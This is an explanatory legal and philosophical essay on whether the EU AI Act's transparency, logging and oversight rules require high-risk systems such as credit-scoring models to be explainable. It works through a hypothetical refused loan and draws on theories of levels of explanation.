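# Does the EU AI Act require explainable AI? Traceability, transparency and the design of high-risk systems

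## The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, sets detailed product rules for "high-risk" systems, adds disclosure duties for systems such as chatbots and deepfakes, regulates large general-purpose models separately, and leaves most other AI alone. The European Commission published a draft in April 2021. Parliament and the member states' governments did not reach a compromise until December 2023 because they disagreed on issues ranging from the law's scope to its enforcement, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the law. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

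Readers disagree about whether the Act's product rules oblige companies to make high-risk systems explainable, so that someone could, for example, give a rejected job applicant or borrower an understandable account of the decision. The Act has no article headed "explainability". It has duties to document, log, instruct and oversee, an article on "transparency", and, much later in the text, a right to an explanation for some of the people affected. When the Commission presented its 2021 draft, it called the requirements on traceability and transparency "strictly necessary". Some readers take that phrase, together with the articles that followed, as a legal duty to build explainable systems, while others see only paperwork requirements. On the most demanding version of the first reading, many of the models that banks and recruiters would like to use could not lawfully go on sale in the EU.

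Lawmakers were worried about opaque AI systems. On the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page, one reason given for the rules is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or public benefits hard to detect. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, includes "a lack of transparency" among the risks the high-risk rules address. Recitals are numbered statements of reasons that come before a law's articles and create no duties by themselves. The lawmakers' worry about opacity doesn't show that the Act bans opaque models, because they could have settled for much less than a ban.

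### A product-safety law

Most of the high-risk chapter follows the pattern of EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer checks its product against a set of essential requirements, signs a declaration that the product meets them, and attaches the CE marking. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the current text, lists the AI Act's equivalent steps as conformity assessment (Article 43), the declaration (Article 47) and the marking (Article 48). Systems without physical packaging carry a digital marking. The company must keep the technical file for ten years. National market surveillance authorities can later order it to correct, withdraw or recall the system.

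For most of the sensitive uses the Act covers, companies check their own compliance. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones currently require an outside assessor. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that will supply much of the detail.

Laws of this type usually set what a product must achieve before it goes on sale and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. A duty to use a particular kind of model would therefore be unusual, but the Act could still impose one in effect by requiring a result so demanding that only one design can achieve it.

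The Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems come next, followed by limited-risk systems, which are mainly subject to disclosure duties, and the large remainder with minimal or no risk.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. One applies to products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. The Commission gives AI for robot-assisted surgery as an example.

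A system can also be classified as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

A provider can avoid the high-risk classification for a system listed in Annex III by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which includes automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. A credit-scoring model would almost certainly meet that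 definition.

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk because of what people use it for, regardless of how complicated the model is, so even a very simple model can be high-risk if it is used for a sensitive job. The 2026 amendment added a list of system types for use in accrediting assessors, which ranges from traditional expert systems to generative AI and agents.

### Provider, deployer and affected person

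The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The affected person is the individual about whom the deployer makes a decision using the system. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer, while one that builds a model for its own use is both provider and deployer. If a bank buys a model and then puts its own name on it or substantially modifies it, the bank takes on the provider's obligations under Article 25.

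Their positions differ a good deal. The provider carries the design requirements. The deployer has a shorter list of duties under Article 26:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign competent people to oversee the system
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- for Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people, inform those people that they are subject to the system

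A deployer using a credit-scoring system must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before the first use (Article 27).

The affected person usually has no dealings with the provider. Article 13 requires the provider to give information to the deployer, and the explanation under Article 86 comes from the deployer. Whether a system is explainable under the Act therefore depends on who receives the explanation. For example, a bank's credit department might be satisfied with an account that is useless to the borrower, and a letter that satisfies the borrower might not help an engineer.

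### The requirements in Articles 9 to 15

These seven articles set out what a high-risk system has to be like:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies and reduces foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the system's whole life.
- Article 10, data: the training, validation and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider examines them for bias.
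- Article 11, technical documentation: before the system goes on sale, the provider writes a file from which authorities can judge compliance.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime.
- Article 13, transparency: deployers can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, with the help of written instructions.
- Article 14, human oversight: people can effectively supervise the system, and can disregard its output or stop it.
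- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system reaches an appropriate level of each and keeps to it.

None of the seven requirements contains the word "explainable" or names a kind of model that a provider must use or avoid. Any duty to make systems explainable has to be inferred, mostly from the verb "interpret" in Articles 13 and 14. Article 8 can support either reading, because it ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. What counts as enough may therefore differ between a credit model and a surgical robot, and it may rise as methods improve.

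### Black boxes, interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Annex III also covers software that sorts job applications. Such software could use an interpretable model, which is simple enough in form that a person can follow its computation directly. For example, a scorecard might give two points for a relevant degree and one point for each year of experience, up to five, and the employer might invite everyone with at least five points. A candidate with the degree and two years of experience gets four points, so anyone can see that they were rejected for being one point short and that another year of experience would have changed the result.

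A vendor could replace the scorecard with a model that adds up the outputs of 600 decision trees, each with dozens of branches, which a training algorithm has fitted to past hiring decisions. This is a black-box model, because although an engineer could print out every step of its arithmetic, nobody could work out from the printout why a candidate got a particular score. Even the simple scorecard is a black box to everyone outside the firm if the vendor refuses to disclose the points.

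A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method, applied after training, to account for a black-box model's output. For instance, a second program could delete one item at a time from a CV, resubmit the CV to the 600 trees and measure how far the score falls. If deleting a language certificate lowers the score most, the program reports the certificate as the main reason for the high score. It infers this reason from changes in the score without tracing the computation inside the trees, and the inference can be wrong.

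Much of the practical dispute is about whether this last category, post-hoc explanations, satisfies the Act. If it does, a provider can keep its black-box model and add an explanation tool, so even a strict reading places fairly little burden on it. If it doesn't, an interpretable model may be the only safe choice.

### The 2026 amendment and the timetable

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of changes, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which included a delay to these rules. The legislators rushed to get it into force before the first deadline, and it took effect six days before, on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The official reasons for the delay were that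 technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, including Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on "nudification" and child sexual abuse tools; the marking duty for older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems |
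| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, an annotated online copy of the provision, carries both the 2027 and the 2028 date above the text. As of December 2026, then, Article 13 binds no one, and arguments about its meaning are arguments about a duty still to come.

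The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14 and 86. It rewrote one subparagraph of Article 11 so that "small mid-cap" companies, as well as small and medium-sized ones, may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The required contents of that documentation stay the same. Article 10 changed a little more, mainly because the rule on using sensitive personal data to detect bias moved to a new Article 4a. Legal commentary on the 2024 wording of the transparency, logging and oversight articles therefore still covers the text in force.

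The amendment did slightly change where Articles 9 to 15 apply. A new Article 2(13) empowers the Commission to limit their application to Annex I products where sectoral law protects people equally well, and machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where they do not apply directly. Neither change affects credit scoring. The amendment also allows the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, to order companies to provide the Office with "explanations relating to" their AI systems. This power mainly covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

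Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A lender could therefore keep using an unchanged credit model from 2027 for years without the model ever having to meet Article 13.

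The start date of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear. The article lies outside the postponed chapter, so on the plain wording of the start-date clause it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right concerns decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems is also worded to cover the whole Regulation, not just the postponed chapter. A borrower who invoked Article 86 against a bank today would have an arguable case, but the bank could credibly object on both grounds.

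### Article 50 and the other sense of "transparency"

Article 50, whose heading also includes the word "transparency", does apply now. It requires disclosure that AI is involved. Providers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative systems must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way; a grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. There are exceptions, notably for law enforcement.

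The transparency duties in Article 50 do not involve giving reasons. If a bank tells users that its website chatbot is an AI, it has done what Article 50 requires for that chatbot, even if nobody at the bank knows how the credit model behind it works. The same system can also be subject to the high-risk requirements, which Article 50(6) leaves unchanged. Article 50 does not generally require the bank to tell a borrower that a model helped decide the application. That duty is in Article 26(11), in the high-risk chapter, and like the other high-risk duties it does not apply until December 2027.

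### A refused loan

The discussion uses one hypothetical case throughout. A software company trains a black-box credit model on past loans and sells it to a bank. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000 applies for a loan. The model outputs a refusal, and the bank follows it. The company first put the model on the market in 2028, so the high-risk rules apply, with no exemption for older systems.

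When a bank uses a software company's AI system to assess a credit applicant, the company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the applicant is the affected person. The system is high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III. The company must supply the bank with a system that meets Articles 9 to 15, with instructions for use. The bank must assign a competent person to oversee the system and must tell the applicant that the system is being used.

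A complete and accurate log would show the three input figures, the time, the model version and the refusal. A loan officer could use it to rule out a typing error in the income field, but not to find out whether the $4,000 balance mattered more than the applicant's age, or whether a $6,000 balance would have changed the decision.

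## The phrase "strictly necessary" and its legal force

The Commission used the words "strictly necessary" in the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 draft (COM(2021) 206). Parliament and the member states' governments receive such a memorandum, the Commission's written justification for a proposal, together with the draft, but it does not become part of the law they adopt.

The phrase appears in section 2.3 ("Proportionality") of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*. The Commission lists requirements for high-risk systems: high-quality data, documentation and traceability, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It calls them "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks to fundamental rights and safety" that AI poses and that other existing laws do not cover.

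The Commission's list of "strictly necessary" requirements includes traceability but not explainability. It pairs traceability with documentation, which suggests that the Commission had records in mind more than the reasoning inside a model. The Commission also claims necessity only for risks that other laws don't cover. Data protection and anti-discrimination law, for example, already cover some of what could go wrong when a lender refuses a loan.

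The sentences on either side of "strictly necessary" are about burdens and costs. Just before, the Commission says it imposes burdens only where a system is likely to pose high risks, and that other systems face "very limited transparency obligations", such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. Just after, it promises that standards and guidance will keep compliance costs down, and calls those costs proportionate to the objectives.

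The Commission had to write something of this kind because point 25 of the EU institutions' agreement on law-making requires it to explain in its memoranda why its proposed measures satisfy the principle of proportionality. Law Insider's *Legislative Instruments Sample Clauses* reproduces that point.

### Recital 66

Recital 66 of the adopted Act contains a similar statement, but adds risk management and cybersecurity to the list of requirements (European Commission, *Recital 66*). It describes the requirements as "necessary to effectively mitigate the risks for health, safety and fundamental rights", and states that they are not unjustified restrictions on trade because no less trade-restrictive measure is reasonably available.

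The recital does not contain the word "strictly", but little can be inferred from its absence. The Commission's 2021 draft of the recital, then number 43, also had only "necessary", so Parliament and the governments did not remove "strictly". The absence of "traceability" is a little more informative. The memorandum has "documentation and traceability", while the recital has "technical documentation and record-keeping", the subjects of Articles 11 and 12. The two expressions probably refer to the same duties.

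The remark about trade is hard to reconcile with the view that the recital sets how much transparency a provider owes. When lawmakers mention less restrictive alternatives, they are answering people who think the law demands too much.

### What "necessary" means in a proportionality test

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law that limits the burdens the EU may impose. The Court of Justice's *Fedesa and Others* (1990) is a standard statement of the test. The case concerned an EU ban on the use of certain hormones in livestock farming. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a ban on an economic activity is lawful only if it meets these conditions:

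- The ban is appropriate for achieving a legitimate objective.
- The ban is necessary for that objective.
- Where several appropriate measures are available, the legislator has chosen the least onerous.
- The disadvantages are not disproportionate to the aims.

The Court upheld the hormone ban. It applies the same test to measures that cost businesses money without forbidding them to trade, as in Case C-8/89, an agricultural dispute (available on BAILII). Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are of this kind.

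Suppose the software company in the loan example complained that its logging and instruction duties cost €200,000 a year and went further than the risk justified. The Commission's reply to that complaint is in the sentence in section 2.3: the risk is serious, other laws leave part of it uncovered, and the duties are no heavier than they need to be. If the rejected applicant complained instead that the company's instructions were not detailed enough for the bank to work out why the model refused the loan, that sentence would not answer the complaint, because the Commission was not discussing how good the instructions had to be.

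In this setting, "strictly necessary" sets an upper limit on what the law may demand. The phrase also sets limits in the Act's own articles. Article 5, for example, allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only as far as is "strictly necessary" for a few listed purposes, but it does not create a duty to use it.

The test also makes a very demanding duty harder to defend than a modest one. If Article 13 obliged every provider to use an interpretable model, the legislators would need to explain why no lighter measure would be enough, such as allowing a black-box model with a well-tested explanation tool. Perhaps they could, but the Commission did not attempt it in 2021. Its impact assessment compared a voluntary labelling scheme, sector-by-sector rules, binding requirements for high-risk systems (with or without voluntary codes for the rest), and binding requirements for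 all AI. These options differed in which systems the law would cover and whether it would be binding, and none concerned the kind of model a provider could use.

### From the phrase to a duty to explain

*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022), a guide to transparency rules for people who build AI systems, quotes the "strictly necessary" sentence as something the proposed Act "states", without mentioning that it came from the memorandum. The guide also describes AI regulation as "converging on requiring transparent AI systems that offer meaningful explanations to stakeholders".

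They were advising engineers and did not set out a legal argument step by step. Their paper does contain most of the material for one, which would run like this:

1. The Commission regards transparency and traceability as strictly necessary for high-risk systems.
2. The Act requires whatever the Commission regards as strictly necessary.
3. A system that is transparent and traceable is an explainable system.
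4. The Act therefore requires high-risk systems to be explainable.

Bell and colleagues warn that post-hoc explanations are often approximations and can be manipulated, but they leave the choice of method to the developer. Some readers go further than Bell and colleagues and conclude that the Act rules out black boxes, because they believe only an interpretable model is truly explainable.

The opening premise is true but incomplete. The Commission was describing draft requirements that it had set out in the articles, so anyone who wants to know what the requirements are has to read the articles.

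The step from "strictly necessary" to "required by the Act" is correct in the sense that high-risk systems will have to meet transparency and logging requirements. These requirements come from Articles 12 and 13, which Parliament and the governments adopted, and they would be the same if the Commission had never written section 2.3. The argument also relies on the phrase to establish how demanding the requirements are, but a phrase about keeping burdens down is poorly suited to that.

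A strict reader can improve the argument by citing the rest of the sentence. The requirements are necessary *to mitigate the risks*, so transparency must be strong enough to mitigate them. If a loan officer cannot discover that the model penalises applicants for their age, the risk of discrimination remains. But this argument relies on transparency alone, whereas the Commission claimed that all five requirements were needed. A provider might deal with age discrimination mainly through the data rules in Article 10 and through testing.

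More explanation also does not always mean less risk. Bell and colleagues describe a system that Portugal's employment agency uses to predict who will stay unemployed for a year or more. It gave job counsellors a post-hoc list of the factors that raised or lowered each person's score. These explanations increased confidence in the decisions but made the decisions somewhat worse.

Bell and colleagues equate transparency with explainability, asserting that regulators write "transparency" where AI practitioners write "explainability". Their table of vocabulary sets the policymakers' terms "transparency", "traceability" and "redress" opposite the technologists' "explainability", "interpretability" and "recourse". They are probably right that the two professions often misunderstand each other. But they also report that researchers have no agreed meanings for these words, and they deliberately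 define "transparency" as broadly as possible, as the degree to which a human can understand an AI system. On that definition, an account of the data a system uses is already an explanation. If "explainable" means only that, Article 13 may well require explainable systems, and a provider could meet much of the requirement with a good manual. The claim that Article 13 requires explainability is controversial only if "explainable" means that someone can follow why the model refused a particular applicant, and a broad definition can't support that stronger claim.

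### How the Court of Justice reads a law

The Court of Justice has final authority over the Act's interpretation. *To Say What the Law of the EU Is* (Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons, 2013), which Lenaerts co-wrote while he was the Court's vice-president, describes its methods. The starting point is the 1982 *CILFIT* judgment. Judges begin with the wording and compare the language versions, which are all equally authentic. They then consider the provision's context in EU law as a whole and its objectives.

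According to Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons, the Court will not use context or purpose to call a clear and precise text into question, because people must be able to rely on what the law says and judges should not take over the legislator's role. Where the text is open to interpretation, the Court prefers a reading that keeps the provision valid and effective, and avoids readings that make one provision duplicate another.

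Article 13 leaves much open, because the Act does not define how transparent is "sufficiently" transparent or what it takes to "interpret" an output. In October 2025 the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, interpreted another undefined term, "bad faith" in trade mark law, by considering its usual meaning in everyday language, its context and the regulation's objectives (judgment available on Lexploria, a case-law database). Lawyers already interpret texts that accompany the AI Act in the same way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on the code for general-purpose models, considers wording, context and purpose, as well as proportionality and practical effectiveness.

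The leading case on recitals is the Court of Justice's *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), which held that a preamble has no binding legal force and is not a ground for departing from the actual provisions of an EU act. The case arose when Swedish prosecutors charged three people over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls. The Court ruled that Sweden could not rely on the preamble to a directive to make exceptions that the directive's articles did not allow.

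The Court of Justice restated the rule and widened it slightly in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005). German customs had demanded that an exporter repay a subsidy on cheese sold to Yugoslavia as Gouda, because the cheese was meant for processing. A recital seemed to limit the subsidy to cheese for direct consumption. The Court held that nobody can use a preamble to interpret provisions "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording", and that the exporter could keep the subsidy if the cheese fell under one of the listed product codes.

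Recitals can still matter a great deal when the articles leave a gap. Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons illustrate this with two judgments on the same airline regulation. In *IATA and ELFAA* (2006), two recitals suggested that "extraordinary circumstances" released airlines from all their obligations to passengers. The articles allowed that defence only against claims for compensation, and the Court followed the articles. In *Sturgeon* (2009), the articles expressly granted compensation for cancellations but not for long delays. The Court extended it to delayed passengers who arrived three or more hours late. It relied partly on a recital that linked long delays to compensation, and more heavily on equal treatment, since both groups of passengers lose time in the same way.

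Recital 66 does not contradict Articles 9 to 15, so the rule in *Nilsson* does not exclude it. But it only names the requirements and the risks, and contains nothing that would help a judge decide what "interpret" means.

An explanatory memorandum carries less weight than a recital because Parliament and the governments adopt the recitals with the articles, while the Commission writes the memorandum alone, before negotiations start. Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons recall an adviser to the Court who doubted that preparatory papers should ever count, because ministers may agree on a text without agreeing on what it means. In *Antonissen* (1991) and later cases, the Court held that declarations made during drafting have no legal significance unless the provision's wording refers to their content.

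The Court now consults published drafting papers more often. In *Ibrahim* and *Teixeira* (2010), it cited a Commission proposal on free movement to confirm a reading it had already reached by other means. It also draws conclusions from changes between a proposal and the adopted text. The Commission had proposed that "natural mineral water" should have properties favourable to health, but the adopted directive contained no such condition. In *Badische Erfrischungs-Getränke* (1997), the Court concluded that the legislator had not wanted one. The same reasoning can apply to amendments that Parliament proposes and the Council rejects, which is relevant to the drafting history of Article 13.

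A judge could therefore cite section 2.3 as modest evidence of why the transparency requirement exists, but would be very unlikely to treat it as the source of a duty that the articles do not contain.

### The reply from purpose

Supporters of the strict reading can defend it even if the phrase "strictly necessary" is not binding. They can argue that Article 13 is vague, that the Court reads vague provisions in the light of their purpose, and that the Commission and the legislators both said the purpose was to protect fundamental rights. *Nilsson* and *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* do not rule out this argument, because reading "interpret" to include some understanding of why the model produced its output is not clearly contrary to the wording.

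Section 3.5 of the memorandum is more helpful here than the famous passage. It explains how the draft would protect rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the right to an effective remedy. If a right is infringed, the Commission writes, ensuring "transparency and traceability of the AI systems", together with strong controls after sale, will make effective redress possible for the people affected. A bare log would not help the rejected loan applicant much, because they need to know what the model counted against them. They may have a discrimination claim if it was age, but probably not if it was only the account balance.

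The Court's past practice gives the reply some force. Max-EuP 2012's *Interpretation of EU Law*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the practical effectiveness of EU law as often the Court's main objective. *Sturgeon* shows how far the judges will go beyond a provision's wording when a recital and a higher-ranking principle support the same reading. The principle in that case was equal treatment, and a strict reader could use the right to an effective remedy in the same way. Recital 27 also supports the strict reader better than Recital 66 does, because it mentions explainability alongside traceability in describing transparency.

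This rules out the most relaxed reading, under which any written manual would satisfy Article 13. It does not establish a ban on black-box models, partly because the stated purposes conflict. In section 1.1, the Commission promises to limit the rules to the "minimum necessary requirements" and not to hinder technological development unduly. Even in section 3.5, while discussing trade secrets, it limits the transparency owed to individuals to the "minimum necessary information" for exercising their right to a remedy. Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons explain that when a law's objectives conflict and have equal rank, the Court uses proportionality to decide between them. The strict reader must then return to the *Fedesa* test and show that nothing less onerous than an interpretable model would work.

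Context is a further difficulty. The legal scholar Petric thinks it misleading to call the Court purpose-driven, and argues that its use of context defines its reasoning better. The context here includes Article 86, which gives some affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer. A judge who wants each provision to have a distinct function will hesitate to read Article 13, which covers what the provider gives the deployer, as a second version of that right.

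### Who chooses the technical solution

The Commission came closest to discussing model choice in section 5.2.3 of the memorandum, where it explained the high-risk requirements. It wrote that the precise technical solutions may come from standards or other specifications, or that providers may develop them from general engineering or scientific knowledge "at the discretion of the provider". It called this flexibility particularly important because providers can choose how to meet the requirements as the technology advances.

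In the same passage, the Commission describes the requirements as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators". It is unlikely to have meant only companies with interpretable models. By 2021, careful firms were selling many black-box systems, for example in medical imaging, and it would have been strange to describe a rule that excluded all of them as existing good practice.

Sections 2.3 and 5.2.3 both belong to the memorandum, so discounting the first for that reason means discounting the second too. Section 5.2.3 has more support in the adopted text, however, because Article 8 ties compliance to the state of the art and no article names a type of model.

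A provider may choose how to meet Article 13, but it must still achieve the result the article requires. The software company may sell the bank a scorecard, or its black-box model with an explanation tool attached. In either case, the bank's loan officer must be able to interpret the refusal and use it appropriately. If the officer cannot do that with the tool, the company has not met Article 13.

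## Levels at which an AI system can be explained

Whether an AI system is explainable depends on which kind of explanation is meant. Suppose a loan officer asks a software company why its model refused an application. The company could reply that the model compares applicants with past borrowers, that it refuses many people with low balances, that it would have approved this applicant with $6,000 in the account, or that its 600 decision trees produced a total of 0.14. All of these replies could be true, but only the third would help the officer tell the applicant what to change. An engineer might prefer a different one.

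In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) urges researchers to adopt some scheme of "levels of explanation" and to state which level they are aiming at. Miller does not insist on a particular scheme or think that a system must offer explanations at every level.

### Five levels

Five levels are enough for the dispute about the AI Act. An explanation has to state different facts at each of them:

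- Decision procedure: what people do with the system's output, including who can override it, which checks they apply and who takes the final decision.
- General logic: what the system is for, which inputs it uses, what kind of method it applies and what data the developer trained it on.
- Global behaviour: how the model's outputs vary with its inputs across the whole range of cases it is meant for.
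- Reasons for one output: which features of a particular input made a difference to the result, and what change would have led to a different one.
- Internal computation: the steps by which the model turns an input into an output, described in terms of parts that someone can identify inside the model.

Much of the literature uses only two categories of explanation. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from a think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities, calls an explanation "local" if it concerns a particular output and "global" if it concerns the functioning of the system as a whole. That definition of "global" covers both general logic and global behaviour, which can take very different amounts of work to explain. A company can describe its model's general logic from the design documents, but to describe the model's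 global behaviour, it has to test the finished model on many cases, and the results may differ from what it expected.

### The refused loan at each level

Suppose the credit model adds up the outputs of 600 decision trees to estimate the risk that an applicant will not repay, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%.

At the level of the decision procedure, the bank could tell the applicant that it sends every application to the model, that a loan officer sees each refusal and can overturn it with a manager's approval, and that the officer let this refusal stand. From this the applicant learns whom to ask for a second look, but not why the model refused the application.

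An account of the general logic would add that the model estimates risk from age, income and account balance, and that the company trained it on past loans. The applicant could then infer that age may have counted, but not whether being 32 helped or hurt. Nobody can work that out from a description of the method, because the effect of age depends on what the model learned from those loans.

To describe global behaviour, the company might run 10,000 test applications through the model. Suppose that among people with incomes near $50,000, the model refuses 40% of those with balances below $5,000 and 15% of those with more. It also refuses people under 35 more often than older people with the same income and balance. An authority checking for age discrimination would want figures like these. The applicant would still not know why they were refused, since the model approved 60% of the people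 in the same income and balance group.

The company can look for the reasons behind this refusal by changing one input at a time and running the model again. The model approves the loan if the balance is $6,000 instead of $4,000. It also approves the loan if the applicant's age is changed to 45. Adding $5,000 of income makes no difference. The applicant can act on the result about the balance, and may have grounds for a complaint because of the result about age. If the bank mentioned only the balance, its explanation would be true but would omit the result that could lead to a lawsuit. Even with both results, an engineer who wanted to remove the effect of age would not know where in the model it arises.

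The internal computation is available in full. One tree tests whether income is below $52,300, then whether the balance is below $4,150, and adds 0.002 to the total. Another 599 trees do something similar, and the sum is 0.14, or 14%. Every step is correct, but the applicant would learn almost nothing from a printout of them. The printout also wouldn't show why the bank chose 10% as the limit, because that choice belongs to the bank's own procedure. An engineer with the whole model could find out how it treats young applicants by running it on new cases, but reading the 600 trees would not be enough.

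Explanations at lower levels contain more detail, but they don't replace explanations at higher levels. A regulator who demanded the full computation, expecting it to cover everything else, could still be unable to tell whether the model discriminates.

### Marr's levels applied to AI

Philosophers of science have worked out similar divisions. The best-known comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that explaining an information-processing system requires studying it at three levels, which he called computational, algorithmic and implementational. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) turns these levels into questions about AI: what the system does and why (computational), how it does it (algorithmic), and where in the hardware it happens (implementational).

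Zednik also uses the example of a loan-risk system, and assigns the questions to different people. The bank teller who enters the data needs to know *what* the system takes in and gives out, for example that dates of birth are entered as year, month, day. The back-office employee who decides on the loan must know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. Examiners need to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with risk. The applicant wants to know which factors counted. For Zednik, the employee, the examiners and the applicant are all asking *why*. Questions about *how* and *where* are mostly for engineers, who have to change the system.

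Zednik uses "why" to ask which regularity in the world the model has picked up. He illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Someone who looked only at its answers would have seen that they were correct. To discover why it gave them, one has to compare the network with the scenes in the photographs. Zednik calls this "looking out" at the environment, as opposed to "looking inside" the system, and thinks it is what most people affected by AI need.

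His treatment of "how" questions shows that an explanation of the internal computation need not be a list of numbers. One study he describes concerned networks that had learned to evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network that works out the inner bracket first should hold the value −1 just after reading the 3, while one that keeps a running total and flips the signs as it goes should hold 6. The researchers trained a second network to read such intermediate values from the activity of the first, and the readings fitted the running total better. Anyone who knows arithmetic can follow this explanation of the network's internal method. However, the researchers had to think of both methods before they could test for them.

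### Creel's three forms of transparency

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, starts from the needs of scientists who depend on software they cannot fully follow. She distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, in the sense of the high-level rules that lead from input to output.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
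- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data used.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and even a scientist who fully understands the algorithm and the code will not discover this by studying them. Another of her examples is risk scores for criminal defendants. If the scores use past arrest counts, and the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the data introduce a bias that nobody can find by reading the program.

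Creel also points out that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces. A company usually understands its training method much better than the resulting model. A description of a credit model's general logic can therefore be accurate and detailed without explaining why applicants are refused. Creel writes that an engineer could trace how every artificial neuron in a large neural network responds to an input without understanding why the network classified it as it did.

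Creel thinks post-hoc tools give people a limited kind of functional transparency. Her example is LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour near a single case. Applied to a diagnostic system, it might give a doctor a short list such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue as the reasons for a diagnosis of flu. The original system does not use such a list; it weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. Creel still thinks the list increases transparency, because it correctly describes how the system behaves around that case, and because a step-by-step record of the original calculation would be useless to the doctor. People who want an explanation at the level of the model's actual computation will reject LIME for the same reason she accepts it, which is that it describes the system's behaviour instead of its calculation.

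### Floridi's levels of abstraction

Floridi (2008), in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, offers a general method for stating levels precisely. An "observable" is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the thing it represents. A level of abstraction is any finite, non-empty set of observables. For the same bottle of wine, a taster uses observables such as colour, acidity and sweetness, while a buyer uses maker, region, vintage and price. Nobody could tell from the buyer's observables whether the wine is sour.

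According to Floridi, stating the level settles in advance which questions make sense and which can be answered in principle. In the loan case, the decision procedure might have only two observables, the model's output (approve or refuse) and the officer's decision (accept or overturn). At that level, one cannot ask about age. Adding age, income and balance makes it possible to ask what difference age made, but not which of the 600 trees was responsible.

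Floridi calls some levels nested. A driver sees a traffic light as red, amber or green, while an engineer building one needs the wavelength. Each colour corresponds to a band of wavelengths, so the engineer can work out the colour from the wavelength, but the driver cannot work out the exact wavelength from the colour. The loan refusal is similar, because any total above 0.10 produces it.

The three philosophers agree that different kinds of explanation can be equally legitimate and that the right one depends on what somebody wants to know. Zednik adds that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person. Creel considers only skilled creators and users, setting aside secrecy and lack of training. Her scheme therefore works better for the company's engineers than for the rejected applicant, who may be uninformed only because the bank has not disclosed anything.

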